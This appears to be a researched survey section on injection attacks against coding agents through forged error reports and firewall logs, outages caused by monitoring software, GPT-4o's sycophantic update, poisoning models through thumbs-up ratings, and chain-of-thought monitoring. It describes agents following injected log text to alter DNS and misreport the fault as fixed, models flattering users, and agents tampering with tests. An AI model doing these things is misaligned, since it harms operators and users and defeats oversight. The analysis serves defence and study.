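Sentry argued that AI model suppliers run their own protective software against such attacks, according to Hyrax. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* gives the same explanation. But the agents in Tenet's tests presumably had whatever protection their suppliers provided, and it failed in most attempts.

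Sentry has a better argument about forged reports, which are hard to tell from genuine ones. Both arrive with the same public key, from a browser that Sentry has never seen before. The only obvious difference is the text, and genuine error messages often recommend commands too.

The argument is weaker when applied to how reports are presented. The forged section worked partly because it looked to the agent like Sentry's own guidance, and Sentry decides how its MCP server presents a report. It could remove the formatting from outsiders' text, or mark clearly where that text begins and ends. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that marking would reduce successful attacks without ending them, which still seems worthwhile.

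Sternberg accepts that Sentry cannot solve the problem alone. He told TechSpective that Sentry cannot see what happens in a customer's agent session once the data leaves its servers, while Anthropic knows too little about each customer's business to tell a legitimate new package from a malicious one. He compared this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who was responsible for what.

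### A blocked request that changed a company's domain records

Tenet presented a second set of attacks, which it called Ghostjacking, on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference in Las Vegas. The most striking attack began with a firewall working as intended.

Cloudflare's firewall blocks hostile requests before they reach a customer's site. An attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block, with a User-Agent header that imitates a security scanner's output. The header reports a fault in the customer's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find its domain. The firewall blocks the request and logs it word for word. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the false finding, changes the DNS records to fix the supposed fault so that the customer's web and email traffic can go to the attacker, and reports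 the problem as resolved.

A firewall can block an attacker's request but record its text in a log, where an AI assistant may later read it and act on the instructions it contains. The firewall has worked correctly in this case, and blocking fewer requests would hardly be an improvement.

Tenet attacked three platforms:

| Platform | How the outsider writes to the record | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
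| Cloudflare | Sends a request that the firewall blocks and logs | Changed the domain's DNS records |
| Datadog | Sends a false alert, using a key published on a website | Ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials |
| Sentry | Sends a false error report, using a public key | Sentry's own agent endorsed the false repair, and a coding agent ran it |

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the agent in the Cloudflare demonstration had one tool for reading the firewall's records and another that could change settings. The agent did not need permission to edit DNS to review blocked requests, so the attack relied on excess permissions as well as injected content. An operator who gave the agent only the reading tool would have prevented the takeover.

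The Sentry attack added a step that makes outsiders' text harder to trace. Sentry's own error-analysis agent, Seer, read the forged report and repeated the attacker's repair as its own finding, so the coding agent received the repair from a source it trusted. Labelling text as untrusted does little good if the first agent to read it rewrites it and drops the label. A filter such as AIOpsShield would have to work on the report before Seer read it.

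### Nine times out of ten

Tenet says in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* that the Cloudflare attack "worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code". If Tenet ran exactly ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. Even 55 per cent would be alarming for an attack that can redirect a company's e-mail.

Claude Code was running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never issued the command that the attacker wanted when Shah tested it in *LogJack*. The two tests differed in many ways, including the repair that the attacker asked for, but the wording of the attacks probably mattered a great deal. Shah used a fixed set of texts. Tenet says that it also had one AI session write attacks on another, using each refusal as a clue to wording the target would accept, until an attack succeeded. A model that resists every text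 in a fixed set may therefore still fail against an attacker who can keep trying on their own copy of it.

SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Tenet also found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but its figures show only that 42 per cent of those companies use Cloudflare and 48 per cent use Datadog. A company that uses either product is at risk only if it has also connected an agent that reads the records and can act on them.

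### What the suppliers changed

Tenet told Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare about the attacks in June. In a statement to SC Media, it said everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the platforms accept that they cannot close the underlying weakness "at their end". Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek quotes a reply from Cloudflare or Datadog, so the platforms' position comes only from Tenet.

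Before the talk, Anthropic fixed a separate flaw in Claude Desktop, its application for personal computers. The researchers had found that a poisoned document could get data out of the application even with its network restrictions on. The document supplied a login token from the attacker's own account, and the gateway that was supposed to control outgoing traffic accepted it. The fix does not stop Claude Code from acting on a log entry.

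In October, Cloudflare (2026) described how it uses AI agents to analyse security alerts for its customers. Ordinary software collects the evidence, and the models interpret it and send recommendations to human analysts. With this design, an analyst would have to accept an agent's recommendation before anything changed, whereas the agent in Tenet's demonstration edited the records itself.

The companies that use the agents therefore have to do most of the work. Tenet released a free tool, agent-jackstop, for Claude Code and Cursor. It blocks outgoing network connections by default, asks a person to approve every command, keeps the agent away from stored credentials and tells it to distrust tool output. Telling the agent to distrust tool output failed in Tenet's own tests, so the other three measures have to provide most of the protection.

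Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the attacks that downloaded a package, but would not reliably have stopped the DNS change, because an agent that manages Cloudflare settings needs a connection to Cloudflare. For that attack, the operator would have to rely on human approval or remove the agent's permission to edit DNS. Approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent presents the change as a repair for a fault it has just found in the log.

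Tenet argues that sandboxes and better prompts "are not enough" and that the remedy is software that watches what an agent is about to do and can stop it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Tenet was launching such a product. It may well help, but the demonstrations don't show that it would work better than removing permissions, which requires no purchase. The advice in IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) also focuses on limiting what agents may do with records that outsiders can write to.

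### Attempts outside the laboratory

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed that criminals had used any of these four attacks. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. CPO Magazine considered it unclear whether anyone had used Agentjacking maliciously.

Attackers have tried something similar. In early 2026 an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw probed nine code repositories belonging to six organisations in about five days. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), a summary of Datadog's own account, describes an attempt on one of Datadog's public projects. Datadog used Claude to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can file. One issue contained instructions for the model to ignore its existing instructions and label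 every issue in the project. Claude replied that it could see "a malicious issue" and carried on sorting.

The result in the Datadog case was good, but the test was easy because the attacker gave a blunt order unrelated to the model's task. The result is weak evidence that a model would resist a forged report that looks like a real error and recommends a plausible fix.

The lack of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary break-in. A company investigating an Agentjacking attack would find that a developer had asked an agent to fix a bug and the agent had then installed a package. The installation would look like routine work unless somebody had kept the error report and read it.

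## Monitoring software that shut down the systems it watched

Most of the incidents so far needed an attacker, but a monitor can also stop a system by accident. It may use up processor time that the system needs, crash the machine it runs on, or copy its own data back to the equipment it reads. Each of the three main cases in this section began with routine work on monitoring software.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

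On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, an outage of more than four hours took down OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API through which other companies use its models. OpenAI's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, traces the failure to a new telemetry service that engineers had added to improve reliability.

OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. In each cluster, a *data plane* does the work, such as running a model to answer a user, and a *control plane* administers the cluster. The control plane includes the API servers. The telemetry service collected detailed control plane metrics, but its configuration made every machine in a cluster send the API servers requests that took a lot of work to answer. In most of the large clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and the control plane failed.

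The data plane can mostly run without the control plane. But OpenAI's services look up one another's addresses through DNS, and DNS in these clusters depended on the API servers, so services that were still running could no longer find the others they needed.

### Why the load grew so fast

According to OpenAI, each operation used more resources as the cluster grew. OpenAI doesn't name the operations in its post-mortem, but a request to list everything running in the cluster would fit this description, because a larger cluster has a longer list.

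Suppose every employee in an office phones the receptionist each morning and asks where all the staff are. With 10 employees she reads out 100 locations, but with 100 she reads out 10,000 and has no time for anything else.

If each of the *n* machines in a cluster sends one request a minute, and each request takes *c* × *n* seconds of processor time, the control plane needs *c* × *n*² seconds of processor time a minute. OpenAI published no figures for the load, so the table uses an invented value of *c* = 0.001, or one millisecond per request for each machine in the cluster.

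| Machines in the cluster | Work per request | Total work per minute | Processors fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.5 seconds | 250 seconds | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2 seconds | 4,000 seconds | 67 |
| 5,000 | 5 seconds | 25,000 seconds | 417 |

A control plane with 64 processors could keep up until the cluster reached about 1,960 machines. At 2,000 it would fall further behind every minute. A test on 50 machines would use less than a thousandth of its capacity, so the problem would not show up.

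### Why nobody noticed in time

OpenAI's engineers tested the service on 10 December by installing it on a staging cluster, a copy used for trials. They saw no problems because the fault affected only clusters above a certain size.

They also checked how much processor time and memory the telemetry service would use in every cluster, because they worried it might take resources from the services running there. Nobody checked the load on the API servers. In the example above, a machine that sends one short request a minute does almost no work itself, even if its requests keep the control plane busy.

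DNS caching then hid the damage. Each machine stores recent DNS answers for a while to avoid looking up the same name repeatedly. These stored answers still worked after the control plane had stopped supplying new ones, and they expired over the next 20 minutes while the rollout continued. Once the caches were empty, all the machines had to look up names again, which multiplied the load on the DNS servers and added to the load on the control plane.

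According to the post-mortem's text, OpenAI deployed the service at 3:12 p.m. Pacific time, but according to its timeline, the change reached the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20. The timeline fits the caching explanation better, because customers began to notice problems at 3:16, only four minutes after the time in the text.

### Locked out of the repair

Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, and by 3:16 they had identified the cause. Removing the telemetry service would have fixed the problem, but they could only remove it through the control plane, which was too busy to respond. The first cluster did not recover until 4:36, and the last recovered at 7:38.

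The engineers tried to regain access by making clusters smaller, blocking network access to the administrative interface to stop new resource-intensive requests, and giving the API servers more capacity. Making clusters smaller could greatly reduce the load. In the example, halving a cluster from 5,000 machines to 2,500 would cut the work from 25,000 seconds a minute to 6,250, a quarter of the original load.

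Recovery caused another overload in some clusters. Many services restarted together and all tried to download what they needed at the same time, so engineers had to intervene manually.

### Was the telemetry service really to blame?

OpenAI's post-mortem calls the service's configuration the root cause. The engineering blog ahmet.im instead calls the telemetry rollout "only a trigger" and the dependence of DNS on the control plane the real cause. Its author also wonders why the DNS servers did not keep returning old addresses, as CoreDNS, a common DNS server for Kubernetes, would have done after losing its connection to the API server.

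Mauskop (2024) works at Render, a hosting company that runs its own Kubernetes clusters. In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, he recognises the failure as one Render had also experienced. He argues that if OpenAI's setup resembled Render's, a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe.

Both engineers were guessing about OpenAI's internal design, but their main argument is sound. If DNS had been able to run without the control plane, users might have noticed little while OpenAI's engineers worked to regain access to it. Other kinds of overload could have exposed the same weakness. The telemetry service was still a major cause of the outage because it overloaded the control plane and locked the engineers out, and independent DNS would not have prevented either problem.

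### OpenAI's five fixes

OpenAI promised five changes:

- roll out infrastructure changes in phases, while monitoring the control plane as well as the services;
- test whether the data plane can survive longer without the control plane, and release bad changes on purpose to check that its systems detect and reverse them;
- build an emergency route to the API servers that works in any circumstances;
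- separate the data plane from the control plane, so that important services do not depend on Kubernetes for DNS;
- make clusters start faster and more reliably, with better caching, limits on the rate of requests for resources needed at startup, and regular drills.

The emergency route would have helped most on the day, since the engineers knew within minutes what to remove. Phased rollouts help only if the early phases include a large cluster and each lasts longer than the caches do. Ten minutes per phase could have been too short to reveal this fault.

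None of the five directly limits how much load a telemetry service may put on the API servers. Kubernetes can give some requests priority over others. One Kubernetes user, writing on ahmet.im, ranks requests from programs below those from administrators and says this helps "a little bit". Such priorities are meant to leave room for an engineer's command when a program floods the servers.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

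Five months earlier, a data-gathering update to CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, had caused a much larger failure. Falcon puts a program called a *sensor* on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of attack. It can also block attacks, but CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), a short version of its first review, says the update was meant to gather telemetry on new attack techniques.

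CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and corrected it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline throughout.

The update was a configuration file that set what the existing sensor detected. CrowdStrike changes such files several times a day to keep up with attackers, according to its *Technical Details*. This one supplied 21 input fields to a sensor whose code handled 20, so the sensor read past the end of the memory set aside for its inputs, as CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains. CrowdStrike's automatic validation had missed the defect. The company and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited it.

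Programmers often make mistakes like this, and usually only one program stops. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes the word processor and other programs keep running. But part of the Falcon sensor ran in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use. After a fault there, Windows' own state may be corrupted, so it stops the whole machine and shows a blue error screen.

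Security companies put sensors in the kernel because a sensor there starts early, can monitor other programs and is hard for malicious software to switch off. But if the sensor crashes, the computer crashes too.

As at OpenAI, the failure also blocked the repair. Many machines crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. By the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was practically complete.

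### Moving sensors out of the kernel

CrowdStrike says the mismatch in this file can no longer happen. The company also began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. These changes make a bad update less likely to reach millions of machines, but they don't change where the sensor runs.

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a Windows platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. CrowdStrike was among the companies it was working with. If the faulty code in CrowdStrike's sensor had run there in July 2024, Windows could have closed the sensor and left the computer running, though unprotected until the sensor restarted. Microsoft also developed a recovery feature that lets a computer that cannot start download a repair over the network, so nobody has to visit it.

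A sensor outside the kernel receives only what Windows passes to it, and may be easier for an attacker with high privileges to disable. Microsoft therefore has to give these sensors enough information and protection to make leaving the kernel worthwhile.

### The Hatch nuclear plant, March 2008

At 2:46 p.m. on 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia shut down automatically while running at full power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* records that the reactor had lost its supply of feedwater, the water that replaces what the reactor boils off. The cause was still under investigation when the plant reported the event.

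According to Boyes and Weiss (2008), in *Protecting Our Cyber Infrastructure*, an engineer was testing a software change on a server that collected data about the plant's water chemistry. He did not know that the supplier's software automatically synchronised values between connected computers. When his code set values on the server to zero, the software copied the zeros to a computer that controlled part of the water treatment system. That computer passed the zeros to the equipment's controller, which treated them as a demand for no flow and closed all seven outlet valves.

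Krebs (2008) gives a different account in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*. He reported that the engineer had installed an update on a business-network computer, that restarting the computer reset data on the control system, and that the safety systems then mistook the missing data for a fall in the water level. But according to the official record, the water did fall, to about 60 inches below the zero mark on the plant's gauge. The fuel stayed covered because its top was about 150 inches below zero. The closed valves explain the loss of water, which makes Boyes and Weiss's version more convincing.

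Emergency pumps restored the level, although operators had to take manual control of one system when its flow became unsteady. The shutdown lasted 48 hours. A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that safety was never at risk.

She also said that technicians had discovered the two-way communication between the business and control networks while reviewing security weaknesses, but had not yet fixed it. Engineers later physically removed all network connections between the affected servers. By 2015 the operators of all US power reactors had committed to isolating safety and security systems with measures such as one-way data links, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste Sector Cyberdependencies* (2015).

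### What read-only access would have prevented

At Hatch, a properly enforced read-only connection would have prevented the shutdown, because the chemistry server could not have sent zeros to the control side. At OpenAI, read-only access would probably have made no difference, because a monitoring program can overload a server with read requests alone. Kubernetes permissions control which requests a program may send, not how much work those requests cause. Similarly, CrowdStrike's sensor was reading memory when it crashed Windows.

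The three failures also allowed different degrees of control. An overload or a crash can stop a system but doesn't let anyone choose what it does instead. Stopping it may be all an attacker wants, though, and anyone able to change the telemetry service's settings could have taken ChatGPT offline without permission to alter ChatGPT itself. The Hatch connection was more dangerous in principle because it carried values. Those values were zeros, but someone in control of the chemistry server might have been able to send other numbers.

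Shared resources can cause shutdowns even when no monitor is at fault. Boyes and Weiss describe a shutdown at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in August 2006. Two pumps that circulated water through the reactor stopped after excessive traffic on the plant's network made their speed controllers unresponsive. The controller for a water treatment system on the same network had also failed. The plant's owner could not establish whether that controller had caused the traffic or failed because of it.

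Problems in a control system can also affect the people monitoring it. In 1999 an operator at the Olympic Pipeline Company in Washington state was working on the computer system that ran a pipeline. Without his knowledge, the system began collecting readings so slowly that critical data reached the operators' display only after the pipeline had ruptured, in an accident that killed three people.

Hatch could cut the connections between monitor and system, but OpenAI and CrowdStrike cannot separate the two so completely. Detailed metrics about a control plane have to come from the control plane, and a sensor has to run on the computer it protects. OpenAI could instead limit the load that telemetry puts on the control plane and reserve some capacity for its engineers. The limit would reduce the engineers' visibility somewhat, because an already overloaded control plane would start rejecting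 requests for metrics just when they most wanted them.

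## ChatGPT's user ratings and the sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's telemetry service took ChatGPT down by overloading the machines that ran it. Four months later, another way of observing ChatGPT, its user ratings, changed how it talked to people. Users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used those ratings to help train a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

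### How a rating changes a model

A click on the button records one person's opinion of one answer. The rating changes nothing until the developer uses it, which can happen in two ways.

User ratings can affect ChatGPT directly through the reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so adding a new one reduces the influence of the others.

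Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The total then depends on how much the ratings count:

| Weight of the ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the ratings make up more than a third of the total, training favours flattery, although no user has changed his mind about anything.

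Ratings can also influence the model indirectly, through the staff who choose between versions. In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares its results with the old version's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product. If managers release whichever version does better, users' opinions shape the model even when no ratings are used to train it.

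*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a post on an online forum, compares this to evolution, because only the updates that keep users coming back survive. The post concedes that the selection pressure is weak, because each test decides only whether to release an update, whereas a reward scores the answers the model writes throughout training.

### The release of 25 April

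*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it the next day.

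OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers thought HH felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, however, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Managers had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and happy users. They released HH, and OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

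OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI was more worried that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

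The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, which training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter users would score better than one that had not. Only the testers, whose judgement did not depend on users' approval, noticed the problem.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, gave most of the detail. Together they show that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, that the A/B test results were favourable, and that managers released it despite the testers' doubts.

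OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports comparing the update with a version trained without the ratings.

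Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion. OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They do not describe how the teams worked this out, but other research makes it plausible. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy may arise when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own business plan, for example, is unlikely to judge the reply neutrally. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

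The newspaper's account also differs from the company's on whether anyone gave a clear warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true, if the team discussed the problem but never put it in a formal test report.

The rollback restored a March update known as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But GG was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had in mind when he wrote that "the last couple of" them had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH, the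 withdrawn update, is unlikely to explain most of these cases because it was in use for only a few days.

### Promises and pressure

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It would give more weight to its testers' judgement, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to base training more on long-term satisfaction. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how developers train models.

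In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that the company had changed how it used feedback, but gave no details. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a product because it is useful. They may also come back because they are lonely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but these people would count as the product's greatest successes on a chart of daily visits.

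GPT-5, which became the default model that same month, was less validating and safer with people in distress. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report. Tangermann takes this to mean pursuing engagement even if it leads to more sycophancy. The quote does not necessarily mean this, since a company could also make better use of ratings by discounting those that reward flattery.

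OpenAI did face commercial pressure, however. ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI presents record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of growth.

OpenAI was still collecting ratings in mid-2026. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that people who have opted out of training can still rate answers, and that this feedback includes the entire conversation, not only the rated answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much ratings count in the reward for its current models.

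### Planting false information with a thumbs-up

The people who rated GPT-4o's answers presumably meant no harm. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) examined whether one ordinary user could use rating buttons to plant false information in a model that everyone shares. Like Sentry's public key, a rating button lets strangers add to a record, in this case the training data.

The attacker can choose the prompt and the rating, but the model has to write the answer. If he asks about a "wag", an animal the researchers invented, the model will probably say it knows of no such animal, which leaves him nothing false to reward. So he tells the model to flip a coin and reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that a wag is not a recognised species if it lands tails. He gives a thumbs-up to the false answer and a thumbs-down to the true one. In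 a stronger version, he ends the prompt with "What is a Wag?", which links the false answer to the question other people will ask.

The coin matters because a rating teaches the model most when it is about equally likely to give either answer. A model that always gives the false answer has little to learn from a thumbs-up. When the researchers tried such prompts on GPT-5, it gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time, close to the ideal 50 per cent.

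They did the training on a much smaller open model, Zephyr-7B-beta. The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. Afterwards they questioned the model without mentioning a coin:

| What the attacker planted | False or insecure answer chosen in multiple choice | Given in reply to an open question |
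|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the attack.

When the researchers mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of hostile ratings, not their share. If that held at ChatGPT's scale, millions of honest users would offer little protection against one user who repeatedly submitted dishonest ratings. But the study did not test more than 10,000 ordinary ratings, a tiny number for a service of that size.

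The multiple-choice results probably overstate the danger. A model guessing at random between two options picks the false one half the time. Without the added question, the attack using the invented animal reached 51 per cent, which may mean only that the model had become unsure. Open questions are closer to normal use, and on those only the insecure-code attack succeeded at the standard scale. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the model gave false answers to 16 per cent of open questions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does sometimes, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact.

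A second training method gave much weaker results, 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers, although the paper calls them comparable. The researchers did not attack a live product. A commercial developer may filter its ratings, and hundreds of coin-flip prompts from one account should be easy to spot. The study gives developers good reason to check for such manipulation.

### Whether repeated retraining settles down

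Even without an attacker, a developer who keeps retraining on users' reactions changes those reactions, because each new model changes what users are used to. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when such repeated retraining settles on a stable model. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

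Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. Each round of retraining picks the settings with the lowest average *loss*, or error, on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if it minimises the average loss on D(θ*).

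Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the settings or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. Otherwise, it can fail to converge.

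A simple case shows what this means. Suppose θ is the number of compliments a chatbot pays per hundred answers. People who have never used it like 10 best, and every compliment they get used to raises that number by *b*. The developer retrains the chatbot to match what its current users like best. With *a* = 10, each round gives

θ(t+1) = *a* + *b*θ(t)

If *b* is 0.5 and the first version gives 10 compliments, the next three give 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The values approach 20, which is *a*/(1 − *b*), and the remaining gap halves each time. If *b* is 1.5, the next three versions give 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and the values keep growing. When the loss is the squared difference between the number of compliments given and the number users want, β equals γ and ε is the size of *b*, so the general condition becomes |*b*| < 1.

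At 20 compliments, users get the number they like best and retraining changes nothing, so the developer's charts look perfect. But 20 is twice as many as users wanted before the chatbot changed their taste. Stability means only that the model fits the data it helped create, and those data do not measure whether users are better off.

Perdomo and colleagues also define a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is taken into account. It can differ from the stable one, but in the compliments example both are 20, because the loss measures only how well the chatbot matches its users' current taste. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether predictors that actively shape their data and still look accurate are truly valuable.

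The theorem gives no guarantee for ChatGPT itself, because it requires a loss with a single, well-shaped minimum, which large language models do not have. Nobody seems to have measured *b* for flattery, either. The theorem still casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. The plan should help if people tire of flattery, but if they get used to it, later surveys will reflect the taste they have acquired.

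### Feedback as correction

User feedback is still useful to developers. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' complaints also helped end the April update within days, after the company's formal tests had missed the problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a "friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

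Having a person make the decision does not by itself make the steering legitimate or wise, since managers read the results for HH and chose it deliberately. A better question is whether the people giving feedback meant to bring about the change. Someone who clicked thumbs-up in early 2025 was judging one answer, and nobody had asked him whether ChatGPT should flatter everybody more. The people who complained that weekend were judging the model's behaviour as a whole and wanted it changed. An attacker who rewards lies about wags also intends the result but has no right to decide what other users are told.

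The style setting does well by this standard, because users who pick "friendly" know what they are asking for and change only their own conversations. It helps much less when a user is delusional, because that person may well choose a companion that always agrees.

For such cases a developer needs a measure of quality that does not depend on users' approval, such as a sycophancy test or the judgement of experienced testers. It also has to keep that measure out of the reward, because a model trained to score well on a check may learn only to satisfy the check. Some developers try to keep chains of thought out of the reward for the same reason. OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a launch fits this approach. However, testers will sometimes block a version that users like and that would have brought more of them back each day, and a company trying to raise daily use by 5 per cent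 will be tempted to overrule them again.

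## Reasoning traces that reached the training reward by mistake

In February and April 2026, Anthropic disclosed two technical errors that had caused its models' chains of thought to be included in the training reward. Anthropic had meant to keep this monitoring record out of the reward, whereas OpenAI had deliberately included another, users' ratings, in ChatGPT's reward.

### Why developers read the reasoning

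A finished answer often doesn't show how the model reached it. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests, and a reviewer reading thousands of lines of code may not notice which it did. The reasoning the agent wrote beforehand may make this clear. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often stated such plans openly and that a second model, reading the reasoning, could flag them. In later tests by OpenAI, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor this reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

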